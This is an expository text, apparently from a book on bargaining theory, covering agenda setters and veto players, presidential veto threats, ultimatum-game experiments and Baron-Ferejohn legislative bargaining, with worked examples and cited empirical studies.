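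If they become steadily more common and the setter's loss is proportional to distance, the setter should offer only its own ideal point. In many cases between these two, the best menu is a range with a minimum, such as everything from 0.4 to 1.

A setter that is more averse to risk offers a wider range of options to reduce the risk of a veto. A setter that expects the veto holder to agree with it offers a narrower range, because a veto is less likely. A veto holder may therefore lose some freedom of choice by seeming agreeable. The ally principle predicts the opposite for experts, who usually get more discretion when they share the principal's aims. Kartik and colleagues explain that the predictions differ because the setter here grants discretion to avoid a veto, not to make use of expertise.

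The result depends on the possibility that the veto holder wants no change. If every possible veto holder wanted at least 0.25, they would all accept 0.5, so the setter would do better by offering only 0.5 to 1 than by offering the full range.

### Patience and the order of offers

A menu also requires the setter to stick to it. If a president refuses everything on the menu, Congress may be tempted to make a better offer. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) studied a setter who can keep proposing indefinitely and cannot commit to later offers, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*.

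A seller who cannot commit to keeping prices high faces a similar problem. Patient buyers wait for the price to fall, so the seller charges little more than the lowest price from the start. This is the *Coase conjecture*, after the economist Ronald Coase. In the two-type example, a moderate who expects Congress to lower its proposal to 0.5 soon, and who doesn't mind waiting, will refuse anything above 0.7, because 0.7 is as far from his ideal as 0.5.

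Congress then gets 0.7 from a moderate president and 0.5 from an extreme one. If π is 0.2, its expected loss is 0.34. It would lose only 0.2 if it were limited to one final offer and proposed 1, so being able to make more offers leaves it worse off.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner found a way around this, which they call *leapfrogging*. Congress begins with a low offer, just under 0.2, which an extreme president accepts. A moderate refuses it because he expects the next offer to be 1, which is about as good for him as 0.2. Congress then knows that he is a moderate, and it has no reason to offer less than 1 because it no longer risks a veto from an extreme president. Its expected loss is about 0.16, almost the same as with the best menu.

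Leapfrogging works in politics because a president who wants a moderate increase may dislike a very small one. A seller can't leapfrog, because a customer who would pay a high price will also accept a low one.

In the general model, with many types and patient players, there is an equilibrium under certain conditions in which the setter does nearly as well as if it could commit to a plan in advance. There can also be an equilibrium in which the setter keeps conceding and the veto holder often gets close to its ideal point. Which one occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other, which the model does not determine. Even the better equilibrium may not give the setter much, because a setter that could commit would sometimes choose to offer the full range.

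### Evidence instead of talk

A veto holder that can prove something about its ideal point need not rely on threats. In the earlier case, threats failed because an accommodating president who wanted 0.7 would also bluff. If presidents could prove that their ideal was no higher than 0.6, perhaps by pointing to a voting record, the accommodating one could not imitate the other two. Congress would offer 0.5 to a president who produced the proof and 1 to any other president.

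Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, showed that this kind of voluntary disclosure can lead to many more outcomes than cheap talk, which can sort veto holders into at most two groups. The veto holder gains by proving something that leaves the setter partly uncertain about its ideal point. It never gains by proving the exact point, since the setter would then offer the least the veto holder would accept.

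The setter may have information of its own. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, the veto holder is unsure what it wants. It could be a legislator who has not studied an issue and depends on the interest group that drafted the bill. Suppose the legislator's ideal is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6, and the legislator judges outcomes by their squared distance from that ideal. Without more information, the legislator refuses any increase. If the group commissions a study that reveals the ideal, a bill of 1 passes half the time.

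The group can do slightly better with a study that also gives a favorable result in one of every eleven cases where the legislator's ideal is −0.6. The legislator knows about these errors but still accepts a bill of 1 after a favorable result, which now happens about 55% of the time. Accepting leaves it no better off on average than refusing. If the legislator's ideal were certain to lie above the status quo, however, the group would do best to reveal nothing, because the legislator would already accept some bill and the group would gain nothing on average from the extra risk.

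### What presidential threats achieve

Guenther and Kernell (2021), in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, examined veto threats that presidents made in official statements to congressional leaders between 1985 and 2016. They counted 844 threatened bills, excluding spending bills. More than three-quarters never reached the president. Of the 186 that did, presidents signed 133, and another 8 became law over a veto.

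Guenther and Kernell traced the provisions that presidents had objected to in the 186 bills and found that threats kept out about half of them, while a far smaller share of comparable provisions that drew no threat were dropped. This comparison is better evidence that threats work than the failure rate, which is not enough by itself because 58% of unthreatened bills that passed one chamber also failed to reach the president.

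They attributed part of this success to the Senate, whose rules give the president's party more influence when it is in the minority. Veto threats signal the president's wishes to a hostile Congress and show the president's allies where to resist. *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills*, from the London School of Economics, describes a similar pattern for riders, which are policy provisions attached to spending bills. Threatened riders were less than half as likely as similar unthreatened ones to survive into the final bill. Threats had little or no effect in the House but made filibusters and the removal of riders more likely in the Senate.

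Presidents choose when to threaten a veto, so these comparisons may still overstate the effect if presidents threaten only where Congress is likely to yield, or understate it if they threaten only where Congress is determined not to.

Jarvis followed 54 threats by President Clinton to see what each side did.

| What Congress did | Clinton vetoed | Clinton did not veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave in | 0 | 16 |
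| Compromised | 2 | 12 |
| Made no real concession | 22 | 2 |

Congress made some concession in 30 cases, and Clinton backed down in only 2. This count leaves out bills that died for other reasons, such as Clinton's health care reform in 1994.

### Concessions after a veto

A veto can also bring a better offer. Of the 24 bills that Clinton vetoed after a threat, Congress took up 10 again, compromising on 8 and giving in completely on 2. It did not pursue similar legislation in the other 14 cases, so the risk of losing the bill was real.

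In *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron (2000) studied the vetoes of earlier presidents on a larger scale. According to a summary on adambrown.info, the book covers all 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, and presidents won concessions in about 80% of re-passed bills. Cameron and McCarty also report strong support for the prediction that vetoes of important bills become rarer near the end of a session.

These figures fit the haggling model, in which Congress learns from a refusal and tries again. But newspapers had predicted most vetoes, according to a study by John Gilmour that Cameron and McCarty cite. If vetoes happened because Congress misjudged the president, they should have come as a surprise.

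Groseclose and McCarty offered another explanation, the *blame-game veto*. In their model, Congress knows what the president will refuse, but voters don't. Congress can show voters how far an extreme president's views are from theirs by sending him a bill he will veto. It gives up a possible policy compromise to make him less popular. In 1991 and 1992, for example, a Democratic Congress pressed ahead with a family leave bill that President George H. W. Bush had publicly opposed, then campaigned on his veto. Groseclose and McCarty found evidence for the model's prediction that a president's approval falls after a veto.

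Using a strict definition, Cameron found few vetoes of this kind in the twentieth century, but Cameron and Gibson argued that such behavior has since become routine. Of 167 vetoes between 1975 and 2018, Congress tried to override 90 and failed 62 times. In the House, 24 of 40 failed attempts fell short by more than 10% of the votes required, so their supporters could hardly have expected to win. In four years, House Republicans passed 54 full or partial repeals of President Obama's health care law that had no chance of being enacted, and they did not try to compromise. Cameron and Gibson suggested that such votes also convince a party's most committed supporters that it is sincere.

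A veto holder cannot win concessions by threatening a veto if the setter wants the veto. The moderate in the two-type model gained because Congress feared a refusal, but a Congress that prefers a campaign issue to a law has no reason to fear one.

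## Why people refuse low offers in ultimatum experiments

A president who vetoes an acceptable bill hopes for a better one later. In experiments, people also turn down money when they will never deal with the same proposer again and so can't gain anything by refusing. Economists study this with the *ultimatum game*, which is the 100-dollar game played by people for real money, and call the veto holder the *responder*. The textbook prediction, derived earlier by backward induction, is that the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest amount possible.

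Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, tested this with 21 pairs of people, who divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. According to lecture slides by Falk, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, when experienced players played the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only 2 proposers offered half. Experience had moved proposers closer to the textbook prediction, but responders still refused 5 of the 21 offers.

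Later experiments gave similar results. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and an average refusal rate of 16%. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand) covered 42 articles published between 1983 and 2012 and found an average offer of 42.3%. Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Across the 75 results, the median sum was $10, and in 64% of them, most participants were economics or business students.

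The refusal rate of 16% understates how willing people are to refuse low offers, because most proposers don't make offers low enough to test that willingness. Presidential vetoes are rare for a similar reason.

Some experimenters ask responders, before they see the offer, to name the lowest amount they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders demand more and proposers offer more with this method.

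Responders might refuse low offers to build a reputation, but that can't explain refusals among strangers who meet only once. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing partners. Responders' behavior changed with experience. For example, they accepted high offers more often, so a single round may not show how they would eventually behave.

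### The cost of being behind

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known explanation in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assumed that people care about their own money but also dislike unequal outcomes, which economists call *inequality aversion*. Suppose the responder's share is x, and x is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − x, so she is behind by 1 − 2x. If each unit of this gap costs her α, the offer is worth

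x − α(1 − 2x)

to her. Refusal gives both players nothing, so there is no gap and it is worth 0. She therefore accepts only if

x ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1, the responder refuses any offer below a third of the total. An offer of $20 out of $100 would leave her $60 behind the proposer, so accepting it would feel like losing $40. A larger α raises the smallest offer she will accept, but it always stays below half, because an equal split leaves no gap to resent.

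A selfish proposer who knows that the responder's α is 1 will offer a third. If he doesn't know α, he has to guess, like Congress facing an unfamiliar president. The table shows what a selfish proposer with $100 would earn on average from each offer, given a mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt suggested.

| Responder's α | Share of responders | Lowest offer they accept | Responders who accept that offer | Proposer's average earnings |
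| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | $0 | 30% | $30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | $25 | 60% | $45 |
| 1 | 30% | $33.33 | 90% | $60 |
| 4 | 10% | $44.44 | 100% | $55.56 |

The proposer does best by offering a third and accepting a 10% risk of refusal. This is fairly close to what people do in the laboratory, but Fehr and Schmidt chose the mix of preferences with ultimatum experiments in mind, so the fit is not an independent test.

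The selfish responders gain most. They would have accepted any offer, but they get $33.33 because the proposer can't tell them from the others, just as the moderate president gained from being mistaken for an extreme one. A responder with α = 1 gets the same money but is no better off than if she had refused, because her resentment at getting less than the proposer cancels out the gain. The proposer still holds her to the edge of her acceptance set, but her dislike of being behind has moved that edge from zero to a third of the total.

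A responder with α = 1 prefers getting nothing to accepting $10, so a proposer who reasons backward must expect her to refuse that offer. Without that preference, merely announcing that she would refuse would not convince the proposer.

Fear of refusal explains only part of proposers' generosity. In the *dictator game*, the proposer divides the money and the other person cannot refuse. A 2011 survey by Christoph Engel found that dictators still gave away about 28% on average. The average in ultimatum games is 40%, which suggests that the right to refuse raises offers by roughly 12% of the total, although the experiments also differ in other ways. Fehr and Schmidt's model allows for generosity with a second weight, on the dislike of being ahead. If each dollar of his lead bothers a proposer as much as losing more than 50 cents, he offers half even to someone who would accept an offer of zero.

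### When people accept less

The formula gives the lowest acceptable offer as a share, so it predicts that a person who refuses $2 out of $10 will also refuse $2,000 out of $10,000. That seems unlikely, and most of the evidence is against it. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer refusals when the sums were larger. But low offers are rare, so it is hard to observe how people respond to them when the sums are large.

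Steffen Andersen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), an experiment in northeast India designed to produce many low offers. The sums to be divided ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the sums grew, people became less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage, and refusals nearly disappeared at the highest stakes.

Proposers take surprisingly little advantage of this. In the 75 results, raising the sum from the smallest to the largest (17.6% of a country's annual income per person) lowered the average offer by less than 6 percentage points. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) found that stake size had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and a small one on dictators' gifts (0.15). One possible reason is that proposers also become more cautious, since a refusal costs them a large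 sum.

Refusals also depend on who or what made the offer. In a 1995 study, Sally Blount asked responders for the least they would accept, and they named lower amounts when a random device set the offer than when a person who stood to gain chose it. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people refused low offers more often when they believed a person had made them than when a computer had, though they still refused some of the computer's offers.

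Fehr and Schmidt's model can't account for this difference, because the money is the same either way. People seem to resent both the unequal split and the other player's choice to offer them little. I expect a school board would meet less resistance if it could blame a state formula for its budget, but these experiments did not test anything like that.

A proposer can also benefit from hiding the size of the total. Suppose he offers $20 to a responder with α = 1. She accepts if the total is $40, because the split is equal, but refuses if it is $100. A proposer with $100 would therefore like her to think he has $40. Straub and Murnighan reported in 1995 that responders accepted lower offers when they didn't know the total.

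The smallest offer a responder will accept also depends on what each side gets after a refusal. In the standard game, refusing removes the gap because both players get nothing. If the proposer would keep $30 after a refusal, refusing would still leave the responder $30 behind, and with α = 1 the least she will accept falls from $33.33 to $23.33. If instead she would get the $30 and he would get nothing, her minimum rises to $43.33, assuming that she doesn't mind being ahead. Resentment therefore protects a veto holder best when a refusal would cause the setter a large loss.

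### Differences between societies

The average offer varies widely between places. Joseph Henrich found an average of 26% among 21 Machiguenga participants in the Peruvian Amazon, while Buchan and colleagues found 51% among 11 participants in Japan. Henrich and others then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and again found large differences. *Social preferences across different populations* describes research in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both the ultimatum and dictator games.

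Some of the refusals in those 15 societies don't fit inequality aversion. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often turned down offers of more than half. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people value the money more than they mind being ahead, so nobody in their model refuses such an offer. Henrich and colleagues suggested that accepting a large gift in these two societies creates an obligation to repay it.

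Comparisons between countries are less reliable than they look, since most use data from only one city in each country. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues compared results from 25 countries and found regional differences in how responders behaved but not in what proposers offered. With one exception, standard measures of national culture did not explain these differences.

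### From money to policy

These results are relevant to only one of the setter model's three cases, the one in which the setter proposes the edge of the acceptance set. Cameron and McCarty pointed out that even in this case, the standard game can't test whether a worse status quo helps the setter, because both sides always get nothing if the offer is refused.

Fairness is also harder to define for policies than for money. Suppose the voter wants to spend 40, the board wants 100, the status quo is 10, and a unit of distance means the same to both. If the board proposes 70, it gains 60 relative to the status quo and the voter gains nothing, which looks as unfair as an offer of $0. But both end up 30 away from their ideals, which looks even.

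If the voter compares her gain with the board's and has α = 1, she rejects anything above 50, and the board loses a third of its gain. If she instead compares how far each of them ends up from their preferred outcome, she has nothing to resent and accepts 70. The two comparisons always agree in the ultimatum game, so we can't learn from those experiments which one voters make.

A veto holder may be unable to make either comparison. Voters in Spencerport knew what the board had proposed but may have had little idea what it really wanted.

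### Testing the setter model in the laboratory

In *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, Lupia (1994) ran elections with students at the California Institute of Technology. Outcomes lay on a line from 0 to 999. Each student received an ideal point and earned more the closer the outcome was to it. In each election, one student, the setter, could propose an alternative to a known status quo, and the others voted on it.

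In 40 of these elections, the voters could see the proposal and proposing was free, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Voters chose the option closer to their own ideal in 233 of 246 votes, almost exactly as the model predicts. The option that gave the median voter more won 35 of the 38 contested elections. There was little sign of people refusing a gain out of resentment. But the setter's ideal point was private, and partitions kept the students from talking to each other, so voters couldn't tell how much the setter stood to gain.

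As predicted, setters also made proposals further from their own ideal point when that point was further from the middle of the line. However, in three of the four experiments they knew only the range from which the voters' ideal points had been drawn, so they could not aim precisely at the edge of the acceptance set. The experiments therefore support the model's account of voters more strongly than its account of setters.

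In the other elections, voters couldn't see the proposal before voting. A setter then has no reason to compromise, because a moderate proposal wins no more votes than an extreme one. Yet in the first three experiments, setters proposed their own ideal point in only 19 of 68 such elections. They seem to have worried about later rounds, since voters learned the result and their own earnings after each election and could punish a setter who took too much. In the fourth experiment, Lupia withheld this information until the end, and the setter proposed their own ideal point in 13 of 14 elections.

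The contrast is striking, but it rests on very few people. Each experiment had only one setter, so the same student was the setter in all 14 of those elections. That student also had better information about the voters than the earlier setters.

An older set of experiments was less favorable to the model. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested Niskanen's assumption that a bureau with a monopoly on proposals can impose whichever outcome it likes best among those that the legislature prefers to the status quo. They found that the monopoly put its holder in a position to bargain with a group of voters, but not to impose that outcome. In this respect their setters resembled proposers in the ultimatum game, who do better than responders but seldom take everything. (Competition is no simple cure, since Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found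 that merely duplicating a bureau was not enough.)

*Veto power in committees* reports a related experiment in which some committees had a member who could block any decision. These committees took longer to decide and reached less consensus than the others. The veto also greatly strengthened the proposer's position, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one.

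At the time of their 2004 review, Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no laboratory work by political scientists on veto games, especially games with repeated play, reputations or an outside audience. The ultimatum experiments give good reason to expect a veto holder to refuse some offers that would leave it slightly richer, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a president or an electorate would do so over a policy.

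## Proposal power when a majority divides a fixed sum

A legislator who wants money for a district needs only a majority, and a colleague who votes No may write the next proposal, unlike the responder in an ultimatum game, who never gets to propose. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) presents the standard model of this situation.

An odd number of members, n, divide a fixed sum. One member, drawn at random, proposes a division, and each has the same recognition probability, 1/n. Under the closed rule, the members vote on the proposal immediately. If a majority accepts it, the game ends. If not, nobody receives anything yet, a proposer is drawn again (possibly the same one), and the payoffs are multiplied by the discount factor δ. Members care only about their own shares.

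### Buying a majority

Suppose three members divide $100 and δ is 0.9. If a proposal fails, each member expects $33.33 from the next round, because all three have the same prospects before the next draw and will divide $100 among them. That money comes a round later, so it is worth $30 today, and a member will accept any offer of $30 or more. The proposer needs one vote besides their own, so they offer $30 to one colleague and nothing to the other, and keep $70.

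With n members, a refusal is worth δ/n of the sum. The proposer buys (n − 1)/2 votes at that price and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

If members don't discount future payoffs (δ = 1), the proposer keeps two thirds in a group of three, 60% in a group of five and 50.5% in a group of 101. The proposer's share never falls below half. In the group of 101, the proposer gets 51 times as much as each of the 50 coalition partners, and the other 50 members get nothing. Impatient members accept smaller shares in exchange for their votes, so when δ is 0.5, the proposer in a group of three keeps 83%.

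The game is fair before the draw because everyone has the same chance of being the proposer. The player drawn then has the advantage, and the other voters can't bargain it away because the proposer can easily replace any one of them.

This derivation assumes that a refusal leads back to the same situation, whatever happened before. Without that assumption, a folk theorem applies, unlike in Primo's model. According to the study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), any division can be an equilibrium in a group of five if δ is above 0.875. For example, if everyone expects an equal split and someone proposes to keep more, a majority votes No, and the next proposer gives the offender nothing and rewards those who refused. Baron and Ferejohn set such outcomes aside by looking for a *stationary* equilibrium, in which members act the same way whenever they face the same choice. One reason is that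 punishment requires members to know the whole history, which is unrealistic if elections keep bringing in new members.

### When members may amend the proposal

Under the open rule in Baron and Ferejohn's model, a randomly chosen second member can either endorse a proposal, which brings it to a final vote, or offer an amendment. If there is an amendment, the members vote on which of the two stays on the floor, and no one can endorse the winner until the next round.

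The proposer must offer more for a vote because the second member can amend the proposal as well as reject it. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, simplified the procedure so that an amendment replaces the proposal automatically. Suppose there are three members, δ is 0.5, and the proposer wants both colleagues to be willing to endorse the proposal. Either colleague could amend it instead and become the proposer a round later, which is worth half of the proposer's share. If that share is X, each colleague must get 0.5X, so X + 2(0.5X) = 100 and the proposer keeps $50, compared with $83.33 under the closed rule.

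The first proposer could also pay only one colleague $25 and keep $75. But half the time the draw would pick the unpaid colleague, who would amend the proposal. The first proposer would then get $25 a round later, worth $12.50 today. This plan brings in $43.75 on average, so it is better to pay both colleagues, and the risk of an amendment therefore widens the coalition from two members to three.

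If δ is 0.9, delay costs less, so the proposer risks an amendment. They ask for about $62 and offer one colleague the rest, and the proposal is amended half the time.

Britz and Gersbach found that in larger groups, a member who would amend a proposal if they had the chance may still vote for it once someone else has endorsed it, because voting it down would waste time. Baron and Ferejohn had overlooked this. The proposer can therefore give a few members the large share needed to win their endorsement and give others only the smaller share needed to win their vote. The table gives Britz and Gersbach's results for 51 members.

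| Discount factor | Proposer keeps, closed rule | Proposer asks for, open rule | Members paid enough to endorse | Average delay, open rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50 of 50 | none |
| 0.5 | 75.5% | 47.1% | 10 of 50 | 4 rounds |
| close to 1 | 51.0% | 26.9% | 7 of 50 | 6.1 rounds |

In the last row, 18 more members get just enough to vote Yes and 25 get nothing. Baron and Ferejohn expected 25 members to be willing to endorse, which would mean an average delay of only one round.

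The right to amend can hurt even the members it should protect. When δ is 0.5, delay under the open rule destroys two thirds of the value on average. The proposer expects 9.6% of the sum, compared with 75.5% under the closed rule, and each of the other members expects 0.47%, compared with 0.49%. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the chamber gives up amendments to get a better-informed bill, but here it might give them up just to save time. Britz and Gersbach suggested that a small representative committee bargain under the open rule and the full legislature then vote on its decision under the closed rule. They studied one class of stationary equilibria and did not rule out others.

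### A member whose consent is always needed

Now one of the three members has a veto, so a proposal passes only if that member and at least one other accept it. The closed rule applies and δ is again 0.9. Let v be the share the veto member expects before a draw.

Suppose first that this member never proposes and the other two are equally likely to. Whoever proposes needs only the veto member's vote and pays what a refusal is worth, which is δv. The veto member gets that amount whoever the draw picks, so

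v = δv

With δ = 0.9 this is true only if v is 0. Hopes of a better offer unravel as they did for Primo's voter: a veto member who expected $10 in the next round would accept $9 today, then $8.10, and so on down to nothing. The other two members expect $50 each, although neither can get a cent without the veto member's consent. This is the reasoning behind Diermeier and Myerson's 1994 result. Having two possible proposers does not help, because only one of them makes an offer at a time. (Rival offers made at the same time would change the result.)

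Now let all three propose with equal chance, and let w be what each of the other two expects. When the veto member proposes, they buy one vote for δw. When someone else proposes, the veto member gets δv. Therefore

v = ⅓(1 − δw) + ⅔δv

and since the three expectations add up to the whole sum, v + 2w = 1. Solving these gives

v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ)

which is 0.73 when δ is 0.9. The veto member offers a colleague $12 and keeps $88, but a colleague who proposes has to offer the veto member $66.

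A member who proposes a third of the time expects $33 without a veto and $73 with one. A member who has a veto but never proposes expects nothing. Even a small chance of proposing makes a large difference to a veto member. If that member proposes with probability p and the others share the remaining chance equally, the veto member's expected share, v, is p(2 − δ)/(2 − 2δ + pδ).

| Chance that the veto member proposes | What the veto member expects |
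| --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 |
| 1% | $5 |
| 10% | $38 |
| 33% | $73 |

Without a veto, a higher chance of proposing can also leave a member worse off. Suppose a proposer is drawn at most twice, delay does not shrink the sum, and the three members have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being drawn each time. The last proposer would keep the full $100, so in the first round the first member's vote costs $40 and the others' votes cost $30 each. When either of the other two proposes, they buy the other's vote and give the first member nothing. The first member therefore expects only $28, and the other two expect $36 each. If the first member has a veto, the others must pay the $40, and the first member expects $52.

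McCarty studied how proposal and veto rights combine in a 2000 article, *Proposal Rights, Veto Rights, and Political Bargaining*. His model gives each member a probability of proposing and a number of votes needed to override that member's veto. Wikisum's *McCarty* reports that each right usually strengthens the other, but that veto rights cease to matter when proposal rights are very unequally distributed. A veto is worth more to members who are patient enough to use it, and less if several members hold identical vetoes and the proposer needs only one of them. If a president favors their own region, the model implies that a veto may modestly reduce local spending projects but is more likely to change who gets them. Cameron noted that nobody had yet tested this prediction.

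The veto member gains most when members are very patient. In the three-member formula, v rises to 0.96 when δ is 0.99 and approaches 1 as δ approaches 1. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter 1994), a discussion paper published two years later, showed that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium and examined two remedies.

One remedy is a deadline. If there is only one draw, whoever wins it keeps everything, so each of the three members expects $33. With δ = 0.9, the veto member expects $43 with two draws and $51 with three, still well below the $73 that member expects without a deadline. The other remedy is to add members who have no veto, so that the veto member proposes less often. In a group of five where each member is equally likely to propose, v falls from 0.73 to 0.58.

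The result that a veto alone is worth nothing depends on several assumptions. Members must value a share less the later they receive it, because if δ were 1, v = δv would hold for any share v. Refusing an offer must not change later offers, so the veto member can't build a reputation for toughness. The members must also know each other's preferences.

The offers fall to zero partly because the status quo pays nobody. If the $100 were an annual budget and the veto member already received $20 a year from it, the offers would fall only to $20, as in Primo's model, where they stop at the status-quo payoff. Finally, the members share no goal except an early agreement, so no proposer has a reason of their own to be generous.

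### What people do when a majority decides

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, compared the two rules in the laboratory. Students in groups of five divided $25, which shrank by 20% after each round without agreement, and each group held up to 15 elections. Dice rolls determined who proposed and, under the open rule, who could endorse or amend the proposal. The observed shares in the table are averages over accepted proposals.

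| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next highest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| First proposals that passed | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The rules had the predicted effects, but under both rules proposers took less than half the amount the model predicts. They also built wider coalitions under the open rule than Baron and Ferejohn's solution implies. In the last five elections, 65% of closed-rule proposals left two members with $2 or less between them, compared with 4% of open-rule proposals. Given how little proposers were willing to ask for, wider coalitions made sense under the open rule, because a proposer who left out two members earned about $5 on average, while one who gave everyone a reasonable share earned about $6.

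Frechette and colleagues attributed much of the gap to a rule of thumb. Voters seemed to regard a fifth of the money, or $5, as their fair share. They refused every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 or more. They were therefore more demanding than the model predicts under the closed rule, where they should accept $4, and less demanding under the open rule, where they accepted $5 even though holding out should have been worth $6.

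Voters judged fairness mostly by their own shares. Those who got enough were willing to approve proposals that left two others with nothing, and neither the proposer's share nor the treatment of the worst-off members significantly affected their votes. The ultimatum game can't show this because it has no third player to leave out.

Voters' demands explain only part of the gap. A closed-rule proposal of $15 for the proposer and $5 for each of two partners would have earned the proposer $13.38 on average, allowing for refusals, but hardly anyone made it. A second experiment gave people more time to learn, with 25 elections, and added a scripted player who made increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, proposers were asking for $12.05 on average. But all the partners refused when the scripted player offered them only about $4, the amount the model predicts.

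*The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled closed-rule experiments published through 2018, excluding those in which some members were stronger than others. About 62% of proposals paid only as many members as the proposer needed for a majority, and 85% of first proposals passed. The table shows what proposers asked for in the first round after they had played five games.

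| Members | Discount factor | Predicted | Observed | Observed when members could talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 83% | 50% | – |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 52% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| 7 | 0.5 | 78% | 26% | – |

Patience should lower the proposer's share, but Baranski and Morton found no significant effect. In groups of three, proposers asked for about half whether delay shrank the sum a lot or not at all. An equal split with one partner would also give them half, and the 26% in groups of seven is close to an equal split among four. The averages combine narrow and wide coalitions, so this is only weak evidence that proposers start from equality within the coalition and then take a little more.

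The working paper finds little support for the predicted shares. The published version, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), describes the same outcomes as "qualitatively in line" with the theory. Both descriptions are fair, because the model correctly predicts who gets more, how many members get paid and how soon they agree, but predicts the proposer's share poorly.

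Retaliation may be part of the reason. In the model, a proposer who fails has the same prospects as everyone else in the next round. In the experiments, members who had refused an offer tended to punish its proposer when their own turn to propose came, and there was some evidence that they also punished the proposer's supporters. Asking for a lot is therefore riskier than in the model, and the stationary strategies that Baron and Ferejohn chose for their simplicity don't describe what people do after a refusal.

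Inexperience also matters, since proposers asked for more as they played more games. The proposer's share also rose toward the prediction when members could send messages before a proposal. In one of the pooled experiments, by Baranski and Kagel, voters used the messages to urge proposers to leave other voters out. Competition to join the coalition lets the proposer offer less for each vote, but it seems to start only when members can communicate.

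Rules of thumb may not fully explain how people vote. Baranski and Morton describe a 2017 experiment in which Fréchette and Vespa mixed in computer-generated proposals and varied the discount factor from 0 to 1, so that voters saw a much wider range of offers. The model then predicted votes better than simple rules did. Data from outside the laboratory also suggest limits to proposal power. Diermeier and Fong, for example, cite Knight's estimates from transportation projects in Congress.

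Kagel, Sung and Winter added a veto player to groups of three in the experiment that found slower decisions and stronger proposers. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007), rejecting a proposal cost "urgent" committees 50% of the money and others 5%. With equal chances of proposing, the formula above gives the veto player 43% of the money in the first case and 84% in the second. Veto players who proposed got more than other proposers, but according to Baranski and Morton's review, they didn't fully exploit their power. The review also describes an experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues in which enlarging a committee removed one player's veto, and the other members gained substantially, as the theory predicts.

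The veto players in the Kagel experiment could also propose, so it did not test whether a member with only a veto would end up with nothing. Voters in Frechette's groups refused every first-round offer below $4 even though a majority could form without them, so it seems very unlikely that a member whose consent is required would accept zero.

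## Competition among several proposers

In Baron and Ferejohn's game any member may get to propose, but the others see only one proposal at a time. The veto holder's position can change completely if several setters make proposals at the same time and she can pick any of them or refuse them all. In 1978, Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such competition restores the median voter's ideal point. The answer depends mostly on whether the setters want different outcomes.

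### Proposals that arrive together

Suppose two setters compete to divide $100 with one veto holder. She splits the money with the setter whose offer she picks, and the other gets nothing. If both offer her $60, either could offer $61 and win for certain. The same incentive exists at every offer up to $97, so she ends up with at least $98. A single setter would give her at most $1.

In *Auctioning off the Agenda*, Čopič and Katz (2012) found a similar result for a legislature with time for only one bill. Members submit rival budgets, a scheduler picks the one that reaches the floor, and it passes if a majority prefers it to the status quo. Suppose five members share $100, and each gets $10 if no budget passes. The winning budget gives two members $10 each, which buys their votes, and gives the scheduler the other $80. Competition among proposers benefits the scheduler, while members who can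 only vote Yes or No still get no more than they would have if the budget had failed.

Policy differs from money because the winning proposal applies to everyone, including the setter who lost. Take the voter who wants to spend 40, with a status quo of 10 and a board that wants 100. If only the board can make proposals, it gets 70. Suppose a taxpayers' group that wants 20 can also put a budget on the ballot. If the board proposes 70, the group can win with 20, which is closer to 40. If the board proposes 55, the group can win with 26. If the leading proposal is not 40, the setter on the other side of 40 would do better by proposing 40, so 40 is the only stable outcome. This holds however extreme the two setters are and whatever the status quo is.

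The table pairs the same board with other rivals.

| What the second setter wants | Outcome | Voter's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no second setter | 70 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 75 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | 30 |

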